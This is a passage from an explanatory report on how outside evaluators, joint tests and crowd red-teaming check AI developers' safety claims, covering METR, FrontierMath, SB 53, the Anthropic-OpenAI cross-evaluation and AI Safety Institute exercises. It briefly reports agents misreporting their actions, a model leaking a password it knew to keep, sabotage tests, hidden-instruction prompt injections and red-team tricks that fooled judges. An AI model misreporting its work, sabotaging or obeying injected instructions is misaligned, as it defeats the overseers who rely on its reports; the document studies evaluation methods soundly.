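METR has continued to use this method. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That May, it reviewed another Anthropic report and published both its original review and the version it updated after Anthropic revised its text, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). METR also plans to assess whole companies, not only single models, and its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists information requested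 from the companies as one of the sources it will use.

### FrontierMath and the verbal agreement

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It had asked the mathematicians who wrote them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3, which, according to Fortune (2025), scored just over 25% on the problems. That same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in the FrontierMath paper for the first time.

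In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025), that many contributors had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use them to train its models.

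Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. For those 50, OpenAI would receive only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it conceded that it should have done so more systematically.

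Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what the verbal agreement was worth. One told Epoch to get it in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that this would help much, because it would be hard to check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and people often train on data without noticing. Another replied that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

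Others thought the promise covered too little. A company that never trains on the problems can still score dozens of experimental models on them and continue with the designs that do best. An OpenAI researcher later said the company had downloaded the problems only long after fixing its training data, and had not used them to guide o3's development. If true, this answers the wider concern, but readers couldn't check it any more than they could check the promise.

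The 50 holdout problems offered a real but limited check. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still see the problem statements, so Epoch would not be testing models on unseen problems. OpenAI could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems is also a small sample. If a model could solve only 5% of fresh problems, it would almost never score 25% on the holdout, and Epoch would notice that a claim of 25% was too high. If it could solve 20%, its holdout score would usually fall between about 9% and 31%, which is no evidence against that claim.

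Epoch AI has since changed how it discloses industry funding and data access, and for its newer work it has changed the arrangements themselves. It promised to tell future contributors about both before they take part, and it publishes a list of funders with amounts. When it corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, it still disclosed on the page for the new version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

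In July 2026, Epoch AI launched a separate set of unsolved research problems that it alone owns. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, and any party can buy access to the verifiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, and Epoch commits to granting access uniformly. OpenAI may still gain an advantage from scoring its own attempts, but its rivals can buy the same access. There are no solutions to leak, since nobody has solved the problems.

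### When an honest report pays

The commenters on LessWrong were arguing about two different quantities. A written contract raises what a company loses if someone catches it lying, and a holdout set raises the chance of catching it. A simple model shows how far a larger loss can make up for a lower chance of detection, and vice versa.

Count the payoff from an honest report as zero. A false report gains g if nobody catches it and costs F if somebody does, and the probability of being caught is q. The expected payoff from lying is therefore (1 − q)g − qF. Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less:

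(1 − q)g − qF ≤ 0

g ≤ q(g + F)

q ≥ g ÷ (g + F)

If g is 1 and F is 9, q must be at least 10%. At exactly 10%, a developer that lied ten times would, on average, gain 1 nine times and lose 9 once, for a net gain of zero.

However, checks often miss false reports. The probability of being caught, q, is the share of reports that someone checks multiplied by the chance that a check exposes a false one. If a check finds only half of false reports, the evaluator must check 20% of reports to reach a q of 10%. If a check finds only one false report in twenty, even checking every report gives a q of 5%, and the reporter still benefits from lying. An evaluator in this position should improve the check or raise F before checking more reports.

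The developer must also be unable to predict which claims the evaluator will check. Suppose an evaluator always checks claims about the model on sale and never checks those about internal models. Even if it checks a fifth of all claims, q is zero for the other four fifths. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing claims at random after the developer has submitted its answers.

The formula assumes that a developer caught lying loses what it gained, but often it will not. A company that launched a product three months early on the strength of a false safety report may keep most of the customers it won. If it keeps the whole gain, its expected profit from lying is g − qF, and honesty is the better choice only when q is at least g ÷ F. With the same figures, the threshold rises from 10% to 11%. But if F is smaller than g, no amount of checking is enough, because the developer profits even when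 it is certain to be caught.

Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure does not fit this model, because nobody appears to have chosen to give a false report. In such a case, the company chooses how carefully to search before answering. Suppose that a careful search would lower the chance of a wrong answer by 10 percentage points. With q at 10% and F at 9, the search saves the company an expected 0.1 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.09 in penalties. So penalties and checks just strong enough to deter lying would justify spending only 0.09 on the search, less than a tenth of what a successful lie would bring. Harsher penalties for honest mistakes would encourage more care, but they would also encourage developers to answer "cannot confirm" to everything. An evaluator that wants corrections has to keep the consequences for the developer small, as METR did when it recorded Anthropic's correction and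 still agreed with the report's main conclusion.

### What a reader can infer from silence

A developer can avoid the risk of a false answer by not answering, but silence protects it less if readers know it was free to answer. Imagine 100 developers, 80 with nothing to hide and 20 with bad news. If readers know that all 100 are free to speak, the 80 will say they have nothing to hide, and readers can infer that the silent 20 have bad news. Now suppose that contracts forbid half of each group to speak. Forty of the 80 must then stay silent, and all 20 developers with bad news stay silent too. A third of the 60 silent developers have bad news, so a reader should raise their suspicion of a silent developer from 20% to 33%. If contracts silenced nine in ten of each group, the figure would be 22%, barely above the 20% the reader started with.

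The same reasoning applies when disclosure is a matter of degree. If every developer has a test score it could publish, the one with the best score has reason to publish it. Readers then think less of those that stay silent, which gives the developer with the next-best score a reason to publish too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It stops if readers cannot tell whether a silent developer has a score.

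The first FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI, and readers could infer nothing from the omission because they did not know Epoch had agreed to withhold a sponsor's name. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* proposed that people ask Epoch direct questions, such as whether it had any undisclosed funder, and that Epoch answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". A refusal would then be visible, but the scheme depends on organisations with nothing to hide answering "no". If they all answered "can't reply" as a policy, that answer would carry no information.

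METR has made it easier to interpret some omissions. It published the questions it put to Anthropic, so readers know what Anthropic had the opportunity to disclose, though not whether Anthropic confirmed each statement. Anthropic marked every redaction in its pilot report where it occurred, and METR, which had seen the full text, attested to this. METR's list of evaluations, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, labels those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships and that of DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. Readers who find no developer assurances about DeepSeek-R1 can therefore tell that no developer took part.

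The review of Opus 4.6 had a more serious gap, because Anthropic could veto publication altogether, not just remove sensitive details. A reader who sees only favourable reviews under such terms cannot know whether there were unfavourable ones. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting the review. If METR announced a review and none appeared, people would ask why. METR says it aims to limit the developer's control to redactions in future.

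The same review shows why a developer might volunteer bad news. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The disclosure did Anthropic little harm, and its private answers on other points led METR to drop one objection and downgrade another. The public is less able to judge these exchanges, because METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave each privately shared fact out of its report.

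### Fines, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), makes some false assurances illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must report to the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their own published safety framework. The act defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

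While considering the bill, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The spot-check condition shows how this cut changes the amount of checking needed. In the table, a false report is worth $10 million to the developer. This figure is invented, and it is small for a company with billions in revenue.

| Penalty when caught | Chance of being caught needed if the developer loses its gain | Chance needed if it keeps its gain |
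|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 as passed) | 91% | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million (SB 53 before the cut) | 50% | 100% |
| $90 million | 10% | 11% |
| $300 million (3% of a turnover of $10 billion) | 3.2% | 3.3% |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and even the smallest of these takes in $1 million in less than a day. The $1 million fine alone would therefore deter few lies from which a developer had much to gain. A developer caught lying would also risk lawsuits, lost customers and staff departures. These losses could far exceed $1 million, and a finding by the attorney general might lead to them, but nobody can predict their size.

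The legislators also exempted a developer's good-faith statements if they are reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption seems meant to protect mistakes like Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. The reasonableness condition is useful because a developer that answers without checking may be sincere but unreasonable. It is less clear whether a private answer to an evaluator about training methods would count as a statement about catastrophic risk at all.

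New York was still considering its own bill when the Future of Privacy Forum published *California's SB 53* in October 2025. The state has since finalised the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it. The last row of the table uses this percentage. At the maximum fine, about a one-in-thirty chance of being caught would be enough to deter a lie worth $10 million to the developer. But the offence concerns answers to the Commission, so misleading a private evaluator does not in itself qualify.

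A fine also requires someone to discover the false claim, and staff are often best placed to do so. An evaluator that samples claims at random may miss a false one, whereas an employee who worked on the training run may already know which claim is false. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but the California Legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. The person who spoke up in the FrontierMath case was a contractor. No version of SB 53 would have covered that person, since Epoch is not an AI developer, but developers also give much of their testing and data work to contractors, who may see things that employees do not.

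Secrecy around official reports also makes a false assurance harder to discover. The California Legislature exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, and developers send the state confidential summaries instead. An evaluator therefore usually cannot compare what a developer told the state with what the developer told the evaluator.

The newest measures rely more on access than on fines. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so breaking it adds only embarrassment to F. Earlier that month, OpenAI had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access could have looked up the training settings that Anthropic's staff misreported to METR, or asked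 several engineers about them in an afternoon. Whether this raises q depends on what the evaluator may do with the answer. If an evaluator finds a false statement but needs the developer's permission to publish the finding, the developer can be caught without facing any penalty.

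## Joint tests by rival developers and by national institutes

An embedded evaluator may see a great deal, but the public still gets only one account of the model. In a joint test, two or more organisations evaluate an AI system under an agreed plan and compare their results, so a careless or dishonest report is more likely to stand out, unless the participants have all made the same mistake. Two rival developers tried a joint test in 2025, and government institutes have run several since 2024.

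### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in-house alignment tests on the other's models. These tests look for harmful tendencies, such as helping with a crime or encouraging a user's delusions. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

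Each company accessed the other's models through its public developer API. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to rely on a promise about which checkpoint would reach customers. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models for the other, which it would not do for an ordinary customer. The results therefore describe the models and not products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

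OpenAI could read Claude's chain of thought, but Anthropic could not use any test that required a model's private reasoning. In one of OpenAI's runs, Opus 4 reasoned that it should not reveal a password and then revealed it. A tester who saw only the answer would have recorded the leak without knowing that the model had recognised the trick. Anthropic's tools also could not carry the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini from one turn of a conversation to the next, which may have made those models perform worse. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface those tools were built for.

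In Anthropic's most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help with any request played the user and invented the surroundings, working from about 250 short instructions. Opus 4 then scored the transcripts without being given the name of the tested model, although a model occasionally named itself. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on which situations the examining model happened to explore.

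On most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did about as well as the best Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests. Anthropic also used a second automated examiner, based on Sonnet 4, which investigated each model 50 times without a list of situations to try. In that test, run the same summer, o3 did no better than the Claude models, so Anthropic's own tests gave different results for how o3 compared with Claude.

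### What the companies could check and readers could not

The companies exchanged results before publishing, to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding. A model's developer is well placed to catch one, since it can rerun a quoted conversation and knows which set-up suits its model. Anthropic, for example, had written its tool instructions as plain text instead of using OpenAI's built-in mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues blame Anthropic's set-up for this. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own tools. Somebody who saw only the scores would have thought Claude much more dangerous than OpenAI's models.

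Neither company could check what the other had left out, and exchanging drafts does not reveal withheld results. Anthropic ran "a selection of our strongest internal alignment-related evaluations", and OpenAI could not know how the rest would have turned out.

Readers could check much less. They got excerpts and summaries instead of the full set of transcripts, and Claude wrote many of the summaries. They could not rerun the tests with the filters relaxed. The companies exchanged their results in private, so readers can't tell whether either softened a finding afterwards. Anthropic did release the materials for some of its tests, including the sabotage test, and anyone can repeat those while the models remain available.

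One of OpenAI's corrections shows how much a result can depend on the reader's trust. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations designed to get round the model's safeguards. An automatic grader scored the Claude models somewhat below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. Claude often steered a request towards something harmless instead of bluntly refusing, and the grader counted this as giving in. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

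Readers have only OpenAI's word and a few examples as evidence for this. I would still give it considerable weight, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent a correction in its rival's favour. Anthropic's praise of o3 is credible for the same reason.

The two companies may have gone easy on each other, because each held the other's results before either had published, and a harsh report could have brought a harsh reply. Both did publish unwelcome findings about themselves and each other, but readers cannot know what a tester that faced no such risk would have written.

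OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, but neither report covered it. Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires experience with models that the tester does not know well. They think releasing test materials openly is easier to do on a large scale.

### One model, three institutes, three scores

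Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to study and test advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. They did not need Meta to tell them which model was behind an interface, so any differences in scores had to come from how the institutes ran and tested the model.

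The institutes chose well-known public tests that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to study the testing process. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The F1 score used for SQuAD2.0 combines precision and recall.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
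|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. When they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its first score had understated the model's arithmetic ability because of a mistake in a few lines of code.

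The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the American institute had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two institutes gave basic instructions and asked for no reasoning. None of them had made a mistake, but the British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do. For a dangerous ability, what the model can do usually matters more, since an attacker will also spend time on the instructions.

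The United States alone ran a third test, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Network's members noted that the worked examples of reasoning had all been in English, and that native speakers could have helped write better ones.

### Scoring a laboratory against the others

Chemical and medical laboratories have long compared their work by measuring portions of the same sample. The organiser of such an interlaboratory comparison converts each laboratory's result into a z-score:

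z = (result − reference value) ÷ standard deviation

The reference value is the best estimate of the right answer, and the standard deviation is the spread expected among competent laboratories. Suppose an evaluator reports a success rate of 0.71 for a model when the reference is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Then z = (0.71 − 0.60) ÷ 0.04 = 2.75. By a common convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 from zero in either direction is a warning, and one further from zero requires action.

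A competent laboratory can receive a warning by chance. If results follow the normal distribution, such a laboratory will land at least 2.75 standard deviations from the reference about six times in a thousand. Ten laboratories that each report on 20 tests produce 200 z-scores, and on average about one will be that extreme. The organiser should ask for the code and transcripts before drawing any conclusion about the people.

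The pilot's figures show that a z-score can flag an unusual result but can't identify its cause. For GSM8K, I use the midpoint of the British and American scores, 95.6, as the reference and assume that competent institutes differ with a standard deviation of two points, a figure I made up for illustration. Singapore's first result then has a z-score of −2.85 and its corrected result one of 0.3, so the warning would have led to a real fault. For SQuAD2.0, I use the middle score, 77.5, as the reference and keep the same standard deviation. The American z-score is then 2.6 and the British −2.1, which would trigger two more warnings, but these scores differ because of different instructions, not a fault.

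A small group of institutes has to fix the standard deviation in advance, for example from earlier rounds, rather than calculate it from the results being compared. The first three GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7 and a standard deviation of 3.4, which gives Singapore a z-score of only −1.1. An extreme result inflates the deviation it is divided by, so with three laboratories no z-score calculated this way can go beyond about 1.15 in either direction. The limit for n laboratories is (n − 1) ÷ √n, so a score of 3 is possible only with at least 11.

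The reference value is harder to establish in AI testing than in chemistry. A chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead in it, but nobody can prepare a model with a known ability to break into networks, so the organiser usually has to use the consensus of the participants. If nine evaluators fail to get past a model's refusals and the tenth succeeds, the tenth will get the worst z-score even though its result is the best.

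Comparing results can also distort them. The institute whose score differs from the rest searches its code for mistakes, while the others have little reason to check theirs, and all of them are tempted to stop checking once the scores agree. After Singapore's correction, the British and American GSM8K scores were still 1.6 points apart, about twice the combined margin of error if the ± figures are standard errors. The institutes discussed registering each experiment's design before running it and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would be sensible precautions.

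### Model judges in ten languages

The Network's second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Institutes and government offices from several countries translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The full English set had 699 prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model classified each response as acceptable or not. People who knew the languages then judged the responses again.

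Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. They do not say which model received which score. The judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

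Most often, a warning in the response misled the judge. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the response as factual and cautious, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

The reviewers were not always a reliable standard either, even apart from their disagreements with one another. The Canadian team translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying *The Waste Land* then no longer worked as a test, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Whether the model had helped with a violation depended on which country's law the reviewer applied.

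The Australian and Japanese institutes repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, with the same settings except for slight differences in how they ran the models. Repeating a test this way can show whether the computing set-up affects the scores, but it cannot assess the quality of the translations, prompts or judge's instructions, because those stayed the same.

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, the UK institute ran Mistral Large on two sets of tasks. The sample sizes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) include repeated attempts at the same tasks. The 130,000 samples on a French test set were 13,000 prompts, each attempted ten times. The 800 on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, were 40 tasks, each attempted ten times in each of two languages.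 More attempts give a better estimate of how the model does on those 40 tasks, but the small number of tasks limits what anyone can conclude about its hacking ability in general.

### Agents and a mix-up between two models

The third exercise, which the Network reported in July 2025, tested agents, meaning models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. In the part that Singapore led, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, some included a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and some were innocent requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for instance by posting a password along with a batch of tweets.

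In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers passed Model A on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on 14% to 35%. These pass rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in a technical failure. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three of the 156 tasks.

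Two other models acted as judges and did worse than the judge used in the language tests, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The second judge scored runs in Telugu and Kiswahili, although its developer claimed support only for English. In one case, both judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

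The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin. Leniency matters a great deal when pass rates are low. If people pass an agent on 23 of 100 tasks and a judge passes it on those and 28 others, the judge passes it on 51 tasks, more than twice as many.

After feedback from the previous exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet where reviewers recorded their own. Other joint tests could copy this small change, because a reviewer who has already seen the judge's verdict is no longer giving an independent opinion.

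Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part with two open-weight models, Model E and Model F. They all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit, for instance, led to almost no additional successes.

The number of attempts at each task mattered more. On Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking exercises, Model F solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others. Two institutes that each ran those 45 tasks once with identical code could get different results on many of them, even if neither made a mistake. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

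Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same tests, reverses the two results, apparently by mistake. Anyone who relied on the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models, and could have discovered the error only by reading the full report, which the Network published. Readers cannot check which account is right by rerunning the tests, because the Network did not name the models.

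### Why agreement can mislead

Singapore's first GSM8K score was wrong, and the institutes noticed because the other two had written different code. If all three had used Singapore's original program, they would all have reported about 90% and would have had no reason to look for the fault.

After the pilot, the Network moved towards common tools. For the cybersecurity tests in the second exercise, the institutes agreed on prompts at the start and used one piece of software, Inspect, which saved time afterwards and made the transcripts easier to compare. But with common tools, the institutes lose the check that caught Singapore's error. In the third exercise, they used a single implementation of Cybench, made by the American institute. UK AISI reports that faults in the test machines came up on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The institutes found these faults by reading transcripts.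 Comparing the institutes' scores would not have revealed them, because they affected every institute.

A shared judge causes the same problem. South Korea's institute ran its own variations of the fraud tests and found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception. The institute suspected that the judges had mislabelled some of that model's failures, but for consistency it had used the same two judges as everyone else. To settle the question, a third judge or people would have had to score those transcripts.

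Hiding the models' names from the judge removes one kind of bias but not others. OpenAI's grader misread Claude's way of declining, an error that did not depend on knowing the answers were Claude's. Vij and colleagues chose a judge unrelated to the models under test so that it would not favour its own family. In Anthropic's tests, Claude wrote the questions, scored the answers and was one of the models compared. If Claude favours answers like its own, hiding the names would not have prevented this.

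Statisticians can put a number on how much agreement is worth. Suppose that n reports estimate the same quantity, that the error in each has variance σ², and that the errors in any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average of the n reports is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m reports would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

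m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten reports and a correlation of 0.3, m is 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7. Another 90 reports of the same kind would raise it only to about 3.3, and it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is also about 3.3. Four independent reports would therefore be worth more than any number of these. But if the ten evaluators changed their methods enough to lower the correlation to 0.1, their reports would be worth about 5.3 independent reports. Once a joint test has several participants, using a second judge or a second code base is likely to help more than recruiting another institute.

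The formula also applies to repeated attempts. If ten attempts at one hacking task have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 1.8 independent attempts, and 400 attempts, ten at each of 40 tasks, count as about 73.

The correlations in these examples are invented, and the real ones would be hard to estimate. Organisers can see that two reports agree, but they need to know the right answers to measure the correlation between errors. They could plant some tasks whose outcome they already know, such as transcripts of successful break-ins, and count how often the evaluators miss the same ones.

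A second clean safety report can add no information if both evaluators have the same blind spots. In the earlier example, an honest tester gave clean reports to 882 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, so a model with one clean report was 98.9% likely to be safe. If a second evaluator has an equally good test with unrelated errors, about 864 safe models and only one unsafe model should pass both tests, and two clean reports raise the probability to 99.9%. If the second evaluator uses the same judge and so repeats the same errors, all 10 unsafe models pass again and the probability stays at 98.9%.

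### Two pipelines for the same twelve tasks

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes later tried to keep the advantages of a common plan without sharing all the code. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports how three agents handled the same 12 office and customer-service tasks in two test environments. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the set-up, then each built its own environment to find out whether this affected the findings. In Korea's version, for example, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and the user took turns.

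The risk was that an agent would leak information during ordinary work, for instance by including an outgoing employee's private details in a handover file. Neither the agents nor the simulated users asked for anything harmful. None of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario, and agents often mishandled data while completing a task.

The institutes also addressed some weaknesses of the earlier exercises. They scored correctness separately from safety, so an agent that failed to send an email got no credit for keeping secrets out of it. Such cases were left out of the safety score and counted separately. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, which the institutes made as factual as they could. For example, a judge had to decide whether an email contained a password-like key rather than whether it contained anything "sensitive".

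The two environments differ in more ways than two runs of the same code, so a disagreement between them is harder to interpret and an agreement is stronger evidence. They are still not two independent tests, because the institutes designed the scenarios together and both used language models as judges. People who read the transcripts found that the judges had sometimes misinterpreted what happened and that some agents had misreported their actions. If both judges accepted the same false claim, the two environments would agree, and only a person comparing the claim with the log of the agent's actions would notice the error.

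## Red-team findings and test questions from many contributors

The institutes in a joint test know one another and can ask for each other's code, but an organiser that invites the public to contribute has to deal with thousands of strangers. Some do crowd red-teaming, competing to make a model misbehave, and others write test questions and submit the answers they believe are right. A developer may gain by leaving a flaw out of a report, whereas a contributor who earns a prize for each flaw gains by reporting one that doesn't exist. The contributor's false report is easier to expose than the developer's omission because it comes with a transcript or an answer that others can check if they have time.

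### Two public competitions

DEF CON is a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas. In August 2023, its AI Village and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, let visitors try to break eight language models over two and a half days. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a slide deck of initial results, reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these as successes on one of 21 challenges, and the graders accepted 2,702. The deck lists an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but those totals give 42.3%. The deck doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures would agree if about 430 submissions were still ungraded.

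Some challenges were easy to grade. A participant who got a model to defame a famous person, for example, had to produce a falsehood that a grader could check on Wikipedia. Accepted findings were harder to interpret. The organisers' later report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part, explains that the data did not label outputs by vendor. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, and others a model with extra safety layers. An accepted finding therefore showed that one of eight very different systems had failed once, and an outsider could not tell which one to retest. For the next challenge, as CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes, the AI Village asked for major flaws missing from the model's published documentation, because it wanted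 more than one-off failures.

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a much larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its targets were agents with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk that must not reveal one patient's records to another. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The judges accepted over 62,000 findings, about one for every 29 attempts.

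### From submission to acceptance

Participants had to work by hand, talking to code-named agents on Gray Swan's platform. The platform recorded the conversations, so nobody could invent a transcript, the crudest kind of false report. Gray Swan also banned multiple registrations and automated tools, and required participants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the competition ended. These rules are harder to enforce. For example, two friends who secretly shared an attack would appear to have discovered it independently.

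Software then judged each submission. For some scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, such as changing another user's record. For others, three language models judged the whole conversation against the success criteria, and the majority decided. Some scenarios used both methods. Program checks reliably reject false claims that the agent took an action, but they cannot determine whether an action was a meaningful violation. The language models can consider the context, though they can also misread it.

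When the organisers read a sample of accepted submissions, they found some that met the criteria as written but defeated their purpose. One scenario forbade the agent to write in French. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times, and the judges accepted this as a long enough French text. In another scenario, a submission counted only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin. A participant told the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so it believed the price was fair. Other participants supplied the forbidden content themselves, disguised, and the agent only gave it back. The organisers published these as examples and did not give an error rate for the 62,000 accepted submissions.

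Even a low rate of false acceptances could distort the comparison between models. Gray Swan (2025) reported accepted findings on 1.47% of chats with the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on 6.49% with the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. If the judges wrongly accepted findings on 0.5% of chats with every model, about a third of the findings against Claude would be false, compared with one in 13 of those against Llama. Llama's true rate would then be about six times Claude's, not 4.4 times as the published figures suggest.

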